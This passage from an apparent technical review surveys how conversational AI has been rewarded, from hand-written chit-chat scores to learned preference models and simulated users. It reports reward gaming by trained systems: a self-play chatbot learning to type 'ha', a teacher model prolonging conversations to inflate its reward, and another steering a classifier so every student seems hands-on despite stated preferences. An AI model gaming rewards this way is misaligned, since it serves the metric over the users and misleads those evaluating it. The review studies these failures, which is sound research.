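A measure that reflects something people like can still fail, because training pushes it beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. In See and colleagues' experiment, the versions that asked questions in 2, 17, 49 and 66 percent of their turns scored 2.84, 2.88, 2.88 and 2.99 for engagingness, a correlation of 0.86. A straight line through these four points predicts 3.02 for a chatbot that asks a question at nearly every turn, but the actual score was 2.74. This is only an illustration, because the differences between the four scores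 are small compared with the noise. Still, a chatbot trained on the question rate would move toward asking a question at nearly every turn, where the prediction fails.

The score can also be gamed in self-play, where the chatbot writes the user's messages as well as its own. The score includes how often the user types "ha", which is some evidence of amusement when the user is a person, but a chatbot talking to itself can raise the score by learning to type "ha". Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that pushing similarity or sentiment to extremes in self-play, or only asking questions, could make the chatbot's replies less diverse.

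The 2020 study by Jaques and colleagues gives little support to their expectation, shared by Saleh and colleagues, that a combination of conflicting measures would be harder to exploit. In the main comparison, the Ψ-learning chatbot trained on all eight measures scored 11.30, lower than each of the eight chatbots trained with the same method on a single measure. With the stronger starting model, the combined reward did better than most of the single ones, but still far worse than no reinforcement learning.

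User sentiment is the clearest case of a measure that predicted ratings but failed as a training target. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that users expressed more positive sentiment in the 100 best-rated live conversations than in the 100 worst-rated. The 2020 chatbots then learned to elicit more positive sentiment from users, but their ratings went down.

### Simulated users as judges

Language models can now simulate a user and estimate how satisfied that user would be. If their ratings match those of real users, they could replace both the copies of themselves that chatbots trained with in 2016 and the formulas that scored those chatbots.

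*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users can stand in for human evaluators, using 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on a maths problem or a document. The best simulated users each had a profile of a real user, including background and writing style, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements on both tasks. Dou and colleagues consider these simulated users a practical alternative to human evaluation.

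*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found weaker agreement on the same 909 conversations. Its simulated user writes a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 after each of the assistant's replies, and the average of these ratings serves as its rating of the whole conversation. Models only instructed to act as a user reached correlations of 0.24 to 0.34 with the real users' ratings, while models trained on logs of real chats reached 0.38 to 0.40. These models rated from the conversation so far, without the detailed profiles that Dou and colleagues used, which may explain part of the weaker agreement.

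A correlation of 0.4 is useful for comparing averages over many conversations, but it is not a reliable guide to any single one. Real users also give little explicit feedback. By an AI model's count, they criticised the assistant in 14 percent of the turns in the training logs and praised it in 1.3 percent. In the rest they carried on without doing either, so a model trained on these logs must mostly infer how satisfied they were.

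Simulated users are also too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its turns were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 and 29 percent for people. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, which volunteered more information and rarely expressed annoyance.

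The ratings were biased in the same direction, with GPT-5.1 rating the agent higher than people did by 18 percent of the scale overall and 55 percent for human-likeness. If a judge overrates every system equally, the ranking stays the same and reinforcement learning is unaffected, because subtracting a baseline removes the constant. But if it overrates particular habits, training would reinforce them. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Describing real customers' behaviour in the instructions made some of the simulated users' habits more human but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people.

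A program can check the outcome of a customer-service task, but this check didn't match users' opinions either. Users considered the task successful in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to open-ended social conversation. The other two studies compared ratings only on maths and documents, so they didn't test social conversation either.

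Naous and colleagues also used their simulated user's ratings as a reward. They trained a small assistant in conversations with the simulated user, then tested it on 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. The share of requirements met rose from 28.8 to 41.4 percent, and training used less than half the computation needed with a separate AI judge. This is a large improvement in following instructions, but another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the checklists. No real users chatted with the trained assistant, so the results don't show whether people would prefer it.

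## What replaced hand-written chit-chat rewards, and where do they survive?

Better chatbots trained with supervised learning and rewards learned from human judgements replaced hand-written rewards for chit-chat. The old design survives mainly in training AI assistants in simulated conversations. One language model now usually plays the user, and another supplies some or all of the score.

### Fewer dull replies without reinforcement learning

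In 2020, Google's chatbot Meena came close to human scores without any reinforcement learning. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes it as an encoder-decoder model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained by maximum likelihood on 867 million pairs of social media messages and replies. It could read up to seven earlier turns, whereas the 2016 chatbot read two.

Crowdworkers chatted with Meena about anything they liked and labelled each of its turns as sensible or not. If a turn was sensible, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. The score is the average of the two percentages. The researchers added the second question because dull replies score well on the first. They built a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". In a static evaluation, readers found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent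 for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. None of the program's replies were specific, so its score was 35 percent.

| Speaker | Score in live chats |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, choosing each word from the 40 most probable | 74% |
| Meena, first version | 72% |
| Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two older chatbots | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |

For each reply, Meena draws 20 complete candidates at random and keeps the most probable one. In a static evaluation, this scored about 10 points higher than a single random draw. Beam search did poorly with the same kind of model. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", it returned near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The random draws included one about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii.

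This method still ranks replies by p(T|S), which put "I don't know" at the top of the list in 2015. If a dull reply has a probability of 10 percent, as in the invented example about age, it has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 draws, and if it appears, the method selects it. If its probability is 1 percent, that chance falls to 18 percent. The method therefore needs a model that rarely gives dull replies. Meena's training data probably helped, because the researchers deleted every message that occurred more than 100 times, which should have removed most of the bare "I don't know" replies.

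In about a third of the live chats with the first version of Meena, a later turn still partly repeated an earlier one. One user asked Meena whether it was lying, and it kept answering that it would love to go to Japan. The researchers wrote a rule that discards any candidate reply that shares a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. The rule helped raise Meena's score from 74 to 79 percent, though the full version also had a filter for offensive replies, which may account for some of the gain.

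This rule has the same purpose as the information-flow reward, but it covers the whole conversation and applies only when the chatbot picks a reply. The 2016 chatbot trained on its penalty and could drift into loops that the penalty missed. Meena never trained on the rule, so it could not learn a way around it.

### A minimum length for replies

Facebook's BlenderBot shows even more clearly how much depends on how a chatbot chooses its replies. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained it by maximum likelihood on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on smaller sets of conversations in which crowdworkers had talked about themselves, shown empathy or discussed a topic they had read about. The chatbot used beam search but couldn't end a reply before 20 tokens, which ruled out "I don't know" as a complete reply.

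For the main test, crowdworkers chatted with each version. Other people read two conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length. The comparison conversations came from Meena's published logs and from chats between two people.

| BlenderBot version | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a human speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, no minimum length | 50% | 21% |
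| 2.7 billion, Reddit training only | 53% | 36% |
| 90 million | 61% | 42% |
| 9.4 billion | 67% | 45% |
| 2.7 billion | 75% | 49% |

Without the minimum length, BlenderBot only tied with Meena, and readers preferred the human speaker almost four times out of five. With the minimum length, the same network beat Meena three to one and nearly tied with people. The version with 90 million parameters also beat Meena, which is almost thirty times larger, and the largest version did worse than the middle one. So size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The extra training on crowdworkers' conversations also mattered, as the row for Reddit training shows.

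The comparison with Meena is weaker because Google had removed some toxic conversations from the logs, and its own employees had held the chats, knowing which chatbot they were talking to. The evidence for the minimum length doesn't depend on these logs. When readers compared conversations that the 2.7-billion-parameter version had with itself, they preferred the version with the minimum length by 83 to 17.

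Roller and colleagues don't believe they came close to solving open-ended conversation, and write that larger models reduce dull and repetitive replies without eliminating them. In 100 live chats, BlenderBot used "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in 100 human conversations, and "have any hobbies" 34 times, compared with none. It relied on these stock questions even though it had never been trained on a reward for asking questions. Readers hardly noticed because each saw only short, separate conversations.

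In both studies, supervised training and a few simple rules could deal with much of the problem that hand-written rewards were meant to solve. The rules were also easier to adjust, because researchers could change the minimum length without retraining the model. Neither team compared its chatbot with one trained on hand-written rewards, so such rewards might still have helped.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

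Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a "manually defined reward function can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, so they wished people could supply the rewards. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can give, so researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements.

People see two or more replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the scores determine how likely people are to prefer reply A to reply B:

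p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The finished reward model can then score any number of new replies.

A learned reward can be wrong too, so researchers kept the KL penalty. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human preferences with this reward:

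R(x) = r(x) − c [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Here q is the policy in training, p is the original model, and c sets the size of the penalty for moving away from p. Jaques and colleagues had used the same objective for their chatbots, but r now comes from people's choices.

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), builds the penalty into the comparison and needs no separate reward model. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, p*, for which r(x)/c = log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z. For two replies to the same message, log Z is the same and cancels:

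[r(A) − r(B)] / c = log [p*(A)/p(A)] − log [p*(B)/p(B)]

The policy's probabilities therefore imply a difference in reward. If training has raised "Twenty-five" from 3 to 6 percent and lowered "I don't know" from 10 to 5 percent, the right-hand side is log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. At c = 1, this implies that people prefer "Twenty-five" 80 percent of the time. If people choose it more often, training moves the two probabilities further apart.

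Researchers also tried adversarial learning, in which the reward comes from a network that learns to tell human replies from generated ones. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes such methods as complex and hard to scale.

### From formulas to learned scorers

Some researchers kept separate scores for separate qualities but had networks learn them from conversations. *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) trained three scorers without human labels, using real conversations as good examples and damaged copies as bad ones. The relevance scorer learns to judge whether two halves of a conversation belong together. The coherence scorer learns to detect when a random sentence has replaced a reply.

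The flow scorer compares an agent's latest turn with its previous one, as the information-flow reward did, but it rewards similarity, which the earlier reward penalized. It learns to give two successive turns from a real conversation a higher cosine similarity than a turn paired with a random sentence. The remark about the train, which scored highest for flow under the 2016 formula, would score lowest here. An exact repetition has the highest possible similarity, so Khandelwal's simulation needs a separate rule that ends a conversation when the agent repeats itself.

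The agent practises with a copy of its network that learns only from human conversations. The three scorers sort each turn into a class: very high if all scores are at least 0.8, high if they lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and low otherwise. A fourth network learns to give higher values to turns in the better classes, and its value f is the main part of the reward:

reward = f − log π

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to its own reply. The second term, which is the half of the KL penalty that the 2016 reward lacked, keeps the replies varied.

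Khandelwal copied the human tests from 2016, with three judges and two datasets, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and PersonaChat (conversations between people with assigned profiles).

| Question | 2016 chatbot: wins, losses | WeaSuL on DailyDialog | WeaSuL on PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better single reply | 40%, 36% | 41%, 28% | 36%, 22% |
| Easier to answer | 52%, 23% | 55%, 12% | 51%, 14% |
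| Better simulated conversation | 72%, 12% | 76%, 13% | 71%, 17% |

WeaSuL's results look like the 2016 chatbot's, except that WeaSuL also won clearly on single replies. If the judges saw 500 messages from each set, its margins of 13 and 14 points are about four standard errors. But the judges compared the 2016 chatbot with the reranked system it was developed from, and WeaSuL with GPT-2, a different network, so their verdicts don't isolate the contribution of the learned scorers. A version of WeaSuL without the reinforcement learning stage appears only in the automatic tests, where it used fewer distinct words. Again, nobody tested the trained system by chatting with it.

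### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao, who had worked on the 2016 chatbot, returned to simulated conversations with a much stronger model. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 to help people write documents and code and solve maths problems. They were concerned that an assistant rewarded for one reply at a time answers immediately, even when asking the user a question would lead to a better result.

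To score a reply, they let the conversation continue for a few turns, usually two, and score the whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has a goal that the assistant can't see. The reward for a reply is the average, over several simulated continuations, of this sum:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The second term is a penalty of λ for each token in the conversation. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

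In one of their examples, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote a program that also removed punctuation and common words, without asking the user. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, and its final program passed every test. The figures below assume λ = 0.0005. They are invented, except for the first program's failure and the second's success.

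| First reply | Task score | Tokens | Cost | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code at once | 0 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
| Asks what the user wants | 1 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.35 |

The question and the wrong code would both get a task score of zero if only the first reply counted, because the question contains no code. The difference appears only when the conversation continues.

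In the 2016 training, a bad turn could get credit for good ones before it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by comparing different replies to the same conversation, so the earlier turns can't favour either reply. Neither the length penalty nor the judge's score in their reward can exceed 1, whereas the information-flow reward had no such limits. They trained their best version with DPO, which penalises drift from the original model.

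In simulated tests, the assistant solved 16.5 percent of the maths problems, compared with 12.5 percent for Llama instructed to ask questions. These percentages are consistent with a test of 200 problems, so the gain would be eight problems, or about 1.1 standard errors. A judge's rating for interactivity on documents rose much more, from 62 to 92. But the training reward already included a judge's rating of engagement, so the interactivity test is partly circular, like the conversation length test of 2016.

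The test with people is better evidence. Each of 201 crowdworkers wrote a document with one of three assistants, without knowing which one, over at least eight turns.

| Crowdworkers' ratings | Untrained Llama | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Document at least good | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Interaction highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The percentages fit groups of 61 and 58 people, which would make the gaps in the last two rows about 2.0 and 2.4 standard errors. People also finished 10.4 percent faster than with untrained Llama. This assistant got higher ratings than the model it started from, unlike the chatbots that Saleh, Jaques and their colleagues trained. But the task was different, because both the reward and the user's ratings could be based on a document as well as the conversation.

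The assistant also sometimes asked questions when it should have answered, a problem familiar from 2016. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding with clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent for untrained Llama, but answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent. A crowdworker in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given. The per-token penalty evidently didn't prevent all unnecessary questions, though it should discourage them.

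### A reward for finding out about the user

Preference training usually fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, so that model represents an average user. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for learning what the current user is like. Natasha Jaques, who led the earlier studies of the KL penalty in chatbots, co-wrote the paper.

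Their assistant plays a teacher, and a small language model plays a student. Some students prefer hands-on activities and others prefer to listen to a lecture or a story, but the teacher isn't told which. After each exchange, a frozen classifier reads the conversation and estimates the probability p of the student's true preference. The simplest reward is how far this estimate is above chance, which is one half here:

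accuracy reward = p<sub>t+1</sub> − 1/2

The alternative rewards only the change since the previous turn:

gain reward = p<sub>t+1</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>

Suppose the teacher asks about the student's preference in the first turn, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there. The gain reward totals 0.4, however long the conversation lasts. The accuracy reward is 0.4 per turn, so it totals 1.2 after three turns and 4.0 after ten. The teacher exploited this by prolonging its conversations, which lowered their quality. The ease-of-answering reward of 2016 also adds to the total at every turn, but the chatbot couldn't increase its total by prolonging conversations because Li and colleagues fixed the number of turns.

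Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each trained teacher with one trained without the curiosity reward:

| Curiosity reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each turn | 63% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy | 75% | 40% |
| Gain in the logarithm of accuracy | 74% | 58% |

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewarding gains doesn't change which policy is best, only how easily training finds it. The theorem doesn't quite apply here because it requires either an endless conversation in which later gains count for less and less, or a reward that is cancelled at the end. In a conversation that stops, the gains add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so the teacher earns more for leaving the classifier certain, even if the lesson is no better. The curiosity reward also had a weight of 9, which may help explain why the version in the second row lost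 on quality.

Another version rewarded the teacher when the classifier was certain, whether or not the classifier was right. This teacher learned to make every student look like the hands-on type, and it kept to hands-on activities even after a student had asked for stories. The frozen classifier has the same role as the frozen model in the ease-of-answering reward, and the teacher learned to influence the classifier's output instead of learning about the student.

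The reward improves on the 2016 work in one respect, because it depends on what the other speaker says, while the ease-of-answering reward was fixed before the partner replied. But one language model played the student and another judged the lessons, so these results don't show whether real students would prefer the teacher.

### Training the simulated user

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the simulated user itself to stay in character. After each turn, a language model scores its consistency from 0 to 1, and this score is the reward. One version of the score checks the turn against the character's description, another checks it against other lines in the conversation, and a third uses questions and answers about the character. The simulated user receives the whole conversation as input. This training made it more consistent than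 supervised training or instructions alone did.

The 2016 rewards included nothing like this. But a consistency reward has its own gap, since it doesn't penalize a speaker who avoids contradiction by never saying anything definite.

A more realistic simulated user matters only if it makes the assistant better for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by changing only the simulated user. Their assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, had conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 given the user's goal, and the average of their scores was the reward.

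In the simplest version, a larger Qwen model was prompted to act as a user. In another, the same model was first trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant's training partner | Judges' score with the acting user | Judges' score with the user trained on real messages | Wins against the untrained assistant, people's choices |
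|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Model acting as a user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Model trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Training with the acting user raised the assistant's score by 20 points on the judges' 0-to-100 scale in conversations with that user, but people liked it no better than before. The negotiating agents of 2017 had shown a similar pattern. Training with the more realistic user produced a small but reliable improvement.

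Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the acting user, which is too cooperative and predictable. The table suggests that the judges also contributed. The same assistant gained 12 points with the other simulated user, which was absent from its training, but people still saw no improvement. The judges apparently rewarded something that people didn't value. Some participants found this assistant's replies thorough, but others found them stiff and full of bullet points.

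Giving the model playing the user a personality, such as impatience, helped somewhat. On WildBench, where other language models grade responses to real users' tasks, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61 percent of the time. The win rate was 55 percent without the personality and 68 percent with a user model trained on real messages. Using a stronger model to play the user made no significant difference, but using a larger model trained on real messages raised the win rate from 68 to 75 percent.

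These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant did please people even though its simulated user was also a language model acting a part. Suh and colleagues borrowed that study's design, so the type of document doesn't explain the difference. The earlier assistant was larger, and its reward included a comparison with a reference result and a penalty for length, while the later assistant's reward depended entirely on the judges. Neither team varied these features separately in a test with people.
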